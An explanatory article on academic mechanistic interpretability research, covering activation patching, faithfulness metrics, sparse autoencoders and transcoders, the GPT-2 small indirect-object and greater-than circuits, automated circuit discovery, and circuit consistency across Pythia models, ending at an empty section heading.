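# The Dependence of Academic Circuit Research on Small Open Models and Released Dictionaries

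## What circuit and feature research needs from a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's output by studying the computation inside the network. A language model, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns that computation during training instead of having it written by programmers. To understand it, researchers have to record the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, called activations, and then change some of them to see what happens. They can rarely do this with the most capable models, because the companies that build them offer them as a service that only lets customers send text and receive text back. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that outsiders often have neither the activations nor any way to intervene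 on them. University researchers therefore work mostly on models they can download, and how much that matters depends on what their methods require.

### How a transformer picks the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

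A layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between positions: for each token, a head computes a weight for every token up to that point and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons, passes each neuron through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result back down to the width of the stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

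$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the combined output of that layer's heads, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the heads add their output. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The whole computation from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

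Each head and MLP only adds to the stream, so the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus the output of every head and MLP so far. A researcher can therefore study what one head contributed by removing its output and leaving the other terms in place. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs to examine.

### Features, circuits and superposition

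A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input or output. For example, a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" from the token "dog" and represent all three in the same vector (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*).

Single neurons are often poor units for finding features, though they seemed the natural choice. Some respond to one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as French text and Base64, a scheme for writing data as letters and digits. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that whole attention heads are no better as units, because they also perform several functions.

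The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions. The features cannot each have their own axis, so each gets a direction that overlaps a little with the others. For example, a two-dimensional activation can store three features, say "French text", "computer code" and "surname", as arrows 120 degrees apart. A feature is easy to read off when it occurs alone, but two at once interfere, so the scheme works only if features seldom occur together. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, with room for a great many almost perpendicular directions. Superposition motivated most of the dictionary work described below, but it is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

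A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a given task. The textbook example has two attention heads. Suppose a text contains the tokens "D" and "urs" (from "Dursley") and later reaches "D" again. An early head has already added to the residual stream, at the position of "urs", the information that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", a later head uses this information to attend to "urs" and raise the logit for "urs" as the next token. Circuits in trained models are messier. The best known, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, involves 26 heads in GPT-2 small.

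### Activation patching and faithfulness

Attention weights and neuron values can suggest which components matter, but only intervening on the model can show which ones do. The standard intervention is activation patching, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations (the clean run), then runs it on the second (the corrupted run). In a third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

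The usual yardstick is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". With made-up numbers, say the difference is +4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Patching one head lifts it from −2 to +2.5. The share of the behaviour restored is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = 0.75$$

A second head moves the difference only to −1.7, a share of 0.05. Patching every head this way maps where the model handles the landmark. The map covers only what differs between the prompts, so it misses a component that registers "a place name comes next", because that component behaves the same in both runs.

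Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that restoring a behaviour tests whether a component is sufficient for it, while breaking the behaviour tests whether the component is necessary. If the answer needs two heads together, restoring either alone achieves nothing, but breaking either ruins the answer. If either head is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, but breaking only one leaves the answer intact. Trained models do contain such backups. In one experiment they cite, other components compensated for about 70% of the effect of a disabled component.

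The results of a patching study also depend partly on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL by either replacing the landmark in the prompt with another or adding random noise to it. Noise produced peaks two to five times higher in the map of important MLP layers.

Faithfulness applies the same arithmetic to a whole circuit. The researcher leaves the proposed circuit alone, overwrites everything outside it, and asks how much of the behaviour survives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

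$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the yardstick averaged over many prompts, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component overwritten. If the overwriting values come from the Colosseum prompt, $m(\varnothing)$ is just the corrupted result, −2. A circuit that scores +3 on its own has a faithfulness of 5/6, or about 0.83.

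Scores from two papers may not be comparable, because studies calculate them differently. Arora and colleagues overwrite components with their averages over a dataset, while *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses values from a randomly chosen contrasting prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists further differences between well-known studies, both in what they overwrite and in what they replace it with. Scores can also exceed 1. In a study of sentences that tempt readers into the wrong grammatical reading, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that scored 3.48, meaning that the circuit alone showed the measured preference far more strongly than the full model did. This can happen when the circuit omits components that counteract the behaviour. Another circuit in the same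 study, in a Gemma model, scored 0.07. According to Barez and colleagues, the typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

Patching is also slow. Each component needs its own forward pass, which is manageable for 144 heads but impractical for millions of neurons and connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, the slopes that measure how much the metric would change if an activation changed slightly. If an activation is 0.5 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 on the clean one, and the slope is 1.5, the estimated effect of patching it is 2 × 1.5 = 3. All the estimates together take two forward passes and one backward pass, the reverse sweep through the network that computes gradients. The approximation can be poor where the function curves sharply, so careful studies check the result with real interventions. Arora and colleagues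 did so on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Using a refined gradient method, they found circuits of about 200 neurons with near-perfect faithfulness on matching verbs to subjects, a result in tension with the view that neurons are the wrong unit.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a model packs its features into overlapping directions, one way forward is to train a second, much smaller network to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector, expresses it as a few active features out of many, and rebuilds the vector from those features. In the standard form:

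$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $h$ is the activation under study, for instance the residual stream at one token after layer 6. The encoder, made up of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$, turns it into $z$, a longer list with one number per feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$, produces the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts all four to make this loss small, on average, over a large body of text:

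$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses to set how strongly feature use is penalized. Without that penalty, the SAE could pass the activation straight through, since it has more features than the activation has dimensions, and would reveal nothing. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but Barez and colleagues explain that the standard SAE doesn't use it because the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which leaves training without a useful gradient.

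Suppose the three arrows on the flat sheet point along (1, 0) for "French text", (−0.5, 0.87) for "computer code" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "surname", and the encoder and decoder both use these directions with zero offsets. French text of strength 2 produces the activation (2, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of this activation with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then rebuilds (2, 0) exactly, so with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the loss of 0.2 comes entirely from the penalty.

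This small example shows two known weaknesses. First, training pushes feature strengths below their true values, because the loss would be slightly lower, at 0.1975, if the encoder returned 1.95 instead of 2. Second, the encoder can miss a feature that occurs alongside another. If French text of strength 2 comes with code of strength 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87) and the encoder returns 1.5, 0 and 0, losing the code feature. Later designs address the first problem, for example by keeping only the $k$ largest features and dropping the penalty. The second is less severe in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it remains.

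The features in a trained dictionary come without labels. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most and guesses what they share. To test the guess, the researcher raises or suppresses the feature's activation and checks how the output changes. This work takes computing time and skill, so researchers quickly began using released sets of dictionaries such as Gemma Scope, built for Google's Gemma 2 models.

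A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the vector it receives. Its loss therefore replaces $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$ with $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2$, where $x$ is the MLP's input and $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction. Once trained, the transcoder can replace the MLP.

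Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because SAE features on either side of an MLP leave the step between them unexplained. Patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames triggers some later feature on one prompt, but not whether it does so in general. With transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation on the prompt multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

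Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison, they could interpret about as many transcoder features (41 of 50) as SAE features (38 of 50). However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a transcoder may match the MLP's output without computing it in the same way.

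### What each step requires, and who can provide it

These methods differ in what they demand of the model under study.

| Step | Read activations | Change activations | Compute the model's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a standard SAE or transcoder | Yes | No | No |
| Label a feature from the text that activates it | Yes | No | No |
| Test a feature by raising or suppressing it | Yes | Yes | No |
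| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measure a circuit's faithfulness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attribution patching | Yes | No | Yes |

Training a dictionary requires gradients only for the dictionary itself. So a company could in principle let outsiders train SAEs on stored activations without releasing the model. Those outsiders could describe features but would have no way to test them.

A service that returns only text supports nothing listed in the table. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this black-box access, in which an outsider can query a system and observe its outputs, and contrasts it with white-box access to weights, activations and gradients. Some services also return the log-probabilities of candidate tokens. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so a researcher can compute the yardstick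 in the patching example but still can't overwrite a head.

Whether outsiders have this access depends on what the developer publishes. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a company's service. An open-weight model, such as GPT-2, Llama, Gemma or Qwen, has trained parameters that anyone may download and run. The weights are enough for everything in the table, given hardware that can hold the model. A fully open model, such as Pythia, also comes with its training data, training code and checkpoints saved during training.

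Much writing on access blurs the last two categories. Even the white-box access that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes for auditors typically leaves out the training data. Researchers can patch a head without that data, but they need it to determine whether the model worked out an answer or memorised it, and they need checkpoints to determine when in training a circuit formed.

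A company's own researchers can still study the internals of its closed models. OpenAI researchers, for example, trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, whose activations nobody outside the company could read.

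## How GPT-2 small became the standard subject, 2019–2023

OpenAI once released models whose activations outside researchers could examine. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, so it held back the full version and released a much smaller one, GPT-2 small, for researchers to experiment with. OpenAI gave the smaller model's size as 117 million parameters, though later papers count 124 million.

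OpenAI then released the larger versions in steps. Solaiman and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, call this staged release and explain that the gaps left time to study risks and benefits. OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters in May 2019 and completed the series later that year with the 1.5-billion-parameter version (*GPT-2 1.5B release*). It published only part of the training text, so GPT-2 is an open-weight model but not a fully open one.

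In June 2020, OpenAI began selling text-only access to GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface) instead of releasing the model. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI said it had published all of GPT-2 after seeing no significant misuse, but chose a commercial product for the much more capable GPT-3. Income was one reason, according to OpenAI's answers to questions at the launch. The company also argued, in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, that it could not adjust access to an open model if harmful uses turned up later. Through 2023, GPT-2 remained the newest OpenAI language model whose activations outsiders could read.

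The smallest version also needed very few computing resources. It uses about 1 GB of memory and runs on a computer without a graphics card, according to the *Model Selection Guide*, an undated online text for interpretability students. For *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), researchers trained each GPT-2 model a little further as a control, which took 1 GPU-hour for the small model and 14 for the largest.

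A model that is released early and is cheap to run can stay in use for years. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on language models' syntactic knowledge, found that 30% of all results concerned BERT, a Google model from 2018, and attributed this partly to BERT's early availability. GPT-2 small had another advantage for circuit research because, from late 2022, it was the model with the best-known circuit.

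### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and three colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. The team chose it because a simple procedure solves it: list the names so far, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

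"Interpretability in the Wild" measured GPT-2 small's performance by subtracting the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the correct name. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences generated from templates with random names, places and objects. The model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

The team switched a head off by replacing its output with its average output over similar sentences containing three different names. An average over the original sentences, which all repeat a name, would still have carried the information that a repetition had occurred.

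Ordinary activation patching cannot separate a head that raises the logit of "Mary" itself from one that only helps a later head do so, because overwriting a head also changes every later component that depends on it. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which tests one route at a time. To test whether a head acts directly on the output, the researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three random names, and save the activations from both runs.
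2. Prepare another run on the original sentence. Fix every attention head at its saved output from the original, except the head under test, which gets its output from the random-name copy.
3. Carry out that run, letting the MLPs recompute their outputs.
4. Save the vector that this run produces at the end of the residual stream.
5. Run the original sentence once more, insert the saved vector at that point, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

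The change cannot affect the other heads, so any fall must come through the direct route. To test a route into another head, the researcher instead saves that head's input, inserts it, and runs everything after it normally.

The team worked backwards from the output, averaging each test over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Only a few late heads had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) cut the logit difference sharply. From the last word of the prompt, these heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, so the team called them name movers. To check the copying, they passed name tokens through each head's weights. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

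Something has to direct the name movers to "Mary" instead of "John". A head decides where to attend by comparing a query, a vector computed at the current position, with keys computed at each earlier position. Path patching into the name movers' queries turned up four heads in layers 7 and 8 that reduce attention to "John". They carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. The team separated the signals by patching in outputs from sentences in which one or both were wrong. If $p$ is 1 when the position signal is right and −1 when it is reversed, and $t$ does the same for the name signal, then roughly

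$$\text{logit difference} = 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

The formula gives 3.30 with both signals intact and −3.30 with both reversed, compared with measured values of 3.55 and −3.16. When both are reversed, the model answers "John". Position matters more than twice as much as the name.

Further path patching traced these signals to heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

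| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use the record left at "went" to detect the repetition |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
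| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend like the name movers, but lower the logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are switched off |

When the team switched off all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The team kept the eight strongest backup heads that didn't already belong to another class, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. They guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but did not test this.

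### How well the explanation held up

With every head outside the circuit switched off, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Unlike the faithfulness formula given earlier, this plain ratio does not correct for a fully overwritten model.

A good faithfulness score is weaker evidence for a circuit than it sounds. The team also built a cruder circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and some of the weaker early heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, so by faithfulness alone half of the proposed explanation was unnecessary.

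Wang and colleagues had anticipated the problem and added a test of completeness. Suppose a model contains two separate sets of heads that can each do the task. A circuit containing only one set would be perfectly faithful but would miss half of the mechanism. To catch this, the researcher removes the same heads, $K$, from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and compares what is left:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

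Here $F$ is the average logit difference. A complete circuit should keep the gap small for every $K$. The 26-head circuit kept it small when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but the 13-head version did not. When the team searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time, however, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's score. The model evidently had ways of doing the task that the circuit left out.

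The third test, minimality, checks whether every head in the circuit contributes. Each one did once the team had removed a suitable set of other heads, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit also led to a prediction about the model's mistakes. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding "Mary had a good day" or a similar sentence before the last sentence raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John left it at 0.4%. "Interpretability in the Wild" concedes that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. It also leaves the MLPs largely unexplained, although switching off all of them after the first layer destroyed the behaviour.

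The paper explained one narrow behaviour in detail, though not completely. It also gave later researchers a task, a method and a list of heads to check their own results against.

### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, applied path patching to a different behaviour of GPT-2 small. Variengien had also worked on the IOI circuit, and the new project came out of a research programme at Redwood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model assigns more probability to endings above 32 than to other endings. The total probability of valid endings exceeded that of invalid ones by an average of 81.7 percentage points.

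"How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?" (2023) studies GPT-2 small because its size made slow, fine-grained experiments practical. The model is weak at mathematics, so the paper uses a simple test about years, which the model could pass. The test leaves out some years because of the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer stores "1700" as one token, for example, so the model would never normally see "17" followed by "00".

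The corrupted prompts have "01" as the last two digits of the start year. A component that raises the probability of years after 32 on the original prompt raises the probability of years after 01 on the corrupted one, which makes its contribution easy to detect. The resulting circuit has seven attention heads and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11. The heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last three MLPs raise the probability of later years. On its own, the circuit scored 72.7%, or 89.5% of the full model's result (the paper's figure).

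The team also studied the MLPs, which the IOI paper had left out. Most of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 had almost no effect on the task. No single neuron computed "greater than", but the combined contributions of the ten most important neurons roughly did.

The circuit also worked on some related prompts, recovering 88.9% of the model's performance on a sentence about the price range of a luxury item. But the model also used the circuit when it should not have. Given a war that "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", it predicted a start year later than the end year. The researchers could not tell whether the circuit reflects some general knowledge of numbers or is a lookup table of memorised years. They suggested that methods based on training data would strengthen the study, but OpenAI had published only a sample of GPT-2's training text.

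### Automating the search

By 2023 the published circuits had enough in common that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) could describe a standard workflow. Researchers pick a behaviour and a way to score it, decide which units to study, and patch repeatedly until only the important connections remain. Conmy, who also co-wrote the IOI paper, and his colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

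ACDC treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each component it overwrites one incoming edge with the value from a corrupted prompt, then checks how much the model's predictions change. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph so far and $H'$ the graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge when

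$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\Vert\, H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\Vert\, H) < \tau$$

The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$. A higher value removes more edges and leaves a smaller circuit.

To test whether ACDC kept the right edges, Conmy and colleagues scored it on how well it separated the edges in published circuits from all the others. Two of their five test circuits came from tiny transformers built to run a known program. The other three came from trained language models, and two of those were the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. In one run on greater-than, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand.

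Overall, ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on greater-than, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the goal was to preserve each task's own metric instead of the full set of predictions, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.46. ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers, because these heads lower the right answer's logit and removing them improves measured performance.

Conmy and colleagues warn that the published circuits used as the answer key had been assembled by hand and probably included some unnecessary edges and missed important ones. An algorithm that found a real connection overlooked by Wang and colleagues would score lower for it. As a partial remedy, the team ran a separate test that needed no published circuit. It measured how many edges a method kept and how closely the smaller graph matched the original model's predictions. This shows whether a circuit is small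 and accurate, but not whether it is the one the model normally uses.

### Why the next paper was cheapest on the same model

Software made GPT-2 small even easier to study. TransformerLens, a library created by Neel Nanda, loads an open model and lets the user record, edit or replace any activation as the model runs. It was formerly called EasyTransformer, which is also the name of the repository where Wang and colleagues published their code. Its quick-start example loads GPT-2 small in one line and returns the model's logits and activations in the next. A newcomer could then open the library's *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that works through the IOI analysis in a web browser.

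Researchers could also use TransformerLens on models other than GPT-2. According to its *Getting Started*, the library uses a single implementation for many GPT-style models, so the same code will run on another model when the user changes the name. Hanna and colleagues had used a different library. Researchers probably stayed with GPT-2 small more because of the accumulated results than because of the library. To test a new circuit-finding method on GPT-2 small, they could use existing prompts, corrupted prompts and a reference answer, whereas on a different model they would first have needed to find a circuit by hand.

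*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI on GPT-2 small because the task has single-token answers and controllable prompts, and because the results can be compared with earlier work. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) also tests circuit-recovery methods on GPT-2 small, using IOI, greater-than and an acronym task. Two papers can't establish how common this is across the field, but they show that researchers were still using the old circuits as reference points four years after the first appeared.

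Teaching material in 2026 still includes GPT-2 small, mostly as a starting point. Many people enter AI safety research through ARENA, a free course. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, which describes the course as of August 2026, lists indirect object identification as one of 12 exercise sets in the interpretability chapter. *New ARENA material* describes additions on newer methods such as attribution graphs. The *Model Selection Guide* recommends GPT-2 small for learning, quick prototypes and work with ready-made dictionaries, but prefers Pythia for "serious research", partly for its training checkpoints. By late 2025, some advice to newcomers made Alibaba's Qwen3 the default for projects and kept GPT-2 small for a first exercise.

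### The case for a shared model organism, and its cost

Biologists learn a lot by concentrating on a few species, such as mice and fruit flies. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small can be useful in the same way, because a close study of one task in one model can reveal phenomena that are likely to occur elsewhere. The team found the backup heads, for example, without looking for them, and only because they knew the circuit well enough to be surprised when it kept working.

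A shared subject also makes results easier to check. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study on its original models, GPT-2 small and a Pythia model, before trying the same experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. TransformerLens supports all three. If a replication fails on the original models, the method or the code is at fault, whereas a failure only on Llama probably means that the models differ. Researchers would struggle to tell these cases apart if every group used its own model.

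*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) makes a bolder claim, comparing GPT-2 small to the white mice of vaccine research. The study tests whether models learn artificial languages that break the rules of human ones. It argues that a small model shows its natural preferences more clearly because a larger one might memorise the patterns, which is reasonable for this kind of experiment. But the paper also asserts that results from GPT-2 small transfer easily to most language models because they share the transformer design. A shared design cannot establish this. Researchers would need to test the results in other models, as medical researchers test results from mice in people.

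The drawback is that a method can become fitted to one network's peculiarities. GPT-2 small was trained with dropout, which Wang and colleagues guessed is part of the reason it has backup heads. The model also represents word order differently from most recent models. The *Model Selection Guide* lists techniques that work on GPT-2 but fail on Llama as a common problem, and suggests differences in attention and position encoding as possible causes. This kind of overfitting could go unnoticed. ACDC's scores were good or near chance depending on the metric, and a researcher who chooses the version that best recovers the IOI circuit has no guarantee that it will suit another network.

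Well-known circuits pose a newer problem now that researchers use language models to do interpretability work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit from memory, down to the positions of individual heads, but wrongly credits the original paper to Anthropic. An AI agent could therefore do well on this task by recalling the literature instead of examining the model, which makes the circuit a poor test for an agent that has read about it, even though its fame made it convenient for testing ACDC.

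Concentration also makes it hard to tell which discoveries are general. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research has covered only three families: one type of image network, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. Rai and colleagues point out that if circuits turned out not to be universal, researchers would have to analyse each new model and task separately. Wang and colleagues saw an early sign that circuits might differ between models when they looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. Like GPT-2 small, it had a small set of heads that acted directly on the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name.

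## Pythia and tests of circuits across sizes and training runs

The GPT-2 models were poorly suited to finding out why GPT-2 medium handled the names differently from GPT-2 small, because OpenAI had released no intermediate training checkpoints and only a sample of the training text. In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a suite of language models designed for such questions.

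### What Pythia offered

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed the public model families and found none that met their conditions for scientific work. They wanted public models trained on public data, with a documented training history, frequent checkpoints, and a consistent design across a wide range of sizes.

| | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 4, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters | 8, from 70 million to 12 billion |
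| Training text | Sample only | Public |
| Order of the text | Unknown | Known, and the same at every size |
| Checkpoints per model | 1 | 154 |

EleutherAI trained each model on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of English text, and trained a second copy of every size on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. It saved the weights once before training, then at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the checkpoint at step 1,000 comes after roughly 2 billion tokens. EleutherAI also published a tool that reconstructs the exact text used at each step.

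Pythia's release includes intermediate checkpoints and training data as well as final weights, so researchers can rerun part of a model's training with one thing changed. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most pronouns switched to feminine forms, which reduced gender bias on the benchmark they were targeting.

The Pythia team put consistency ahead of performance. It used one layer design at every size, although common advice was to avoid that design in models below 6 billion parameters. It also gave each model separate matrices for input and output tokens because earlier work suggested that this makes models easier to interpret. The models still performed about as well as others of their size.

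Pythia originally had one training run per size, so a researcher could not tell a general result from an accident of that run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run had its own seed, a number that determines the random starting weights and how the training text is shuffled into batches. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs at 410 million parameters. But agreement between runs on individual multiple-choice questions was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes it reasonable to ask whether models with similar accuracy also work the same way inside.

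### The same steps in different heads

Pythia's makers contributed to the largest test of circuits on the models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed four simple behaviours across the full 300 billion tokens of training. Two were indirect object identification and greater-than, the tasks behind the best-known GPT-2 small circuits. The others were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name and making a verb agree with its subject ("the keys on the cabinet are").

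Ordinary patching would have been too slow for finding circuits at so many checkpoints, so the team scored every connection with a refined form of attribution patching. They then searched for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. They did this for models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models, they measured only behaviour because finding circuits would have taken too much compute.

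The models learned each task after similar amounts of text, whatever their size. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning. On indirect object identification, the two largest models learned more like the 160-million-parameter model than like the models in between.

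Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Successor heads make the model more likely to predict the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Late in training, head 5.9 stopped being the main successor head, while head 11.0 took on more of that role. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall with these changes.

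To find out whether the method of solving the task had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to trace the indirect-object circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M. It follows the same three steps as the circuit in GPT-2 small: induction heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to it, and the name movers raise the logit of the other name. In the last step, copy-suppression heads also lower the logit of the repeated name.

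For each step, the team switched off that step's heads and measured the effect on the logit difference. They then divided this effect by the effect of switching off every component that could have acted at that point. For example, they compared the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers with the influence of all heads upstream of the name movers. The resulting shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads in the last step. They stayed stable after the circuit formed and were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

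This is good evidence that the main steps persist when the heads that perform them change, but weaker evidence that the whole algorithm stays identical. With a share of 50%, other components could still matter a great deal, and a test built around three known steps is not designed to find a fourth. The models also differed by size; for instance, Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads, while the larger models did.

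A type of head can recur in another model family and have the opposite effect on the task. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers are copy-suppression heads that work against the right answer. In Pythia, heads with the same general behaviour help. Both names are already likely answers by the time these heads act, and the heads reduce the likelihood of whichever name has appeared more often, which is the wrong one.

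### Few neurons recur between training runs

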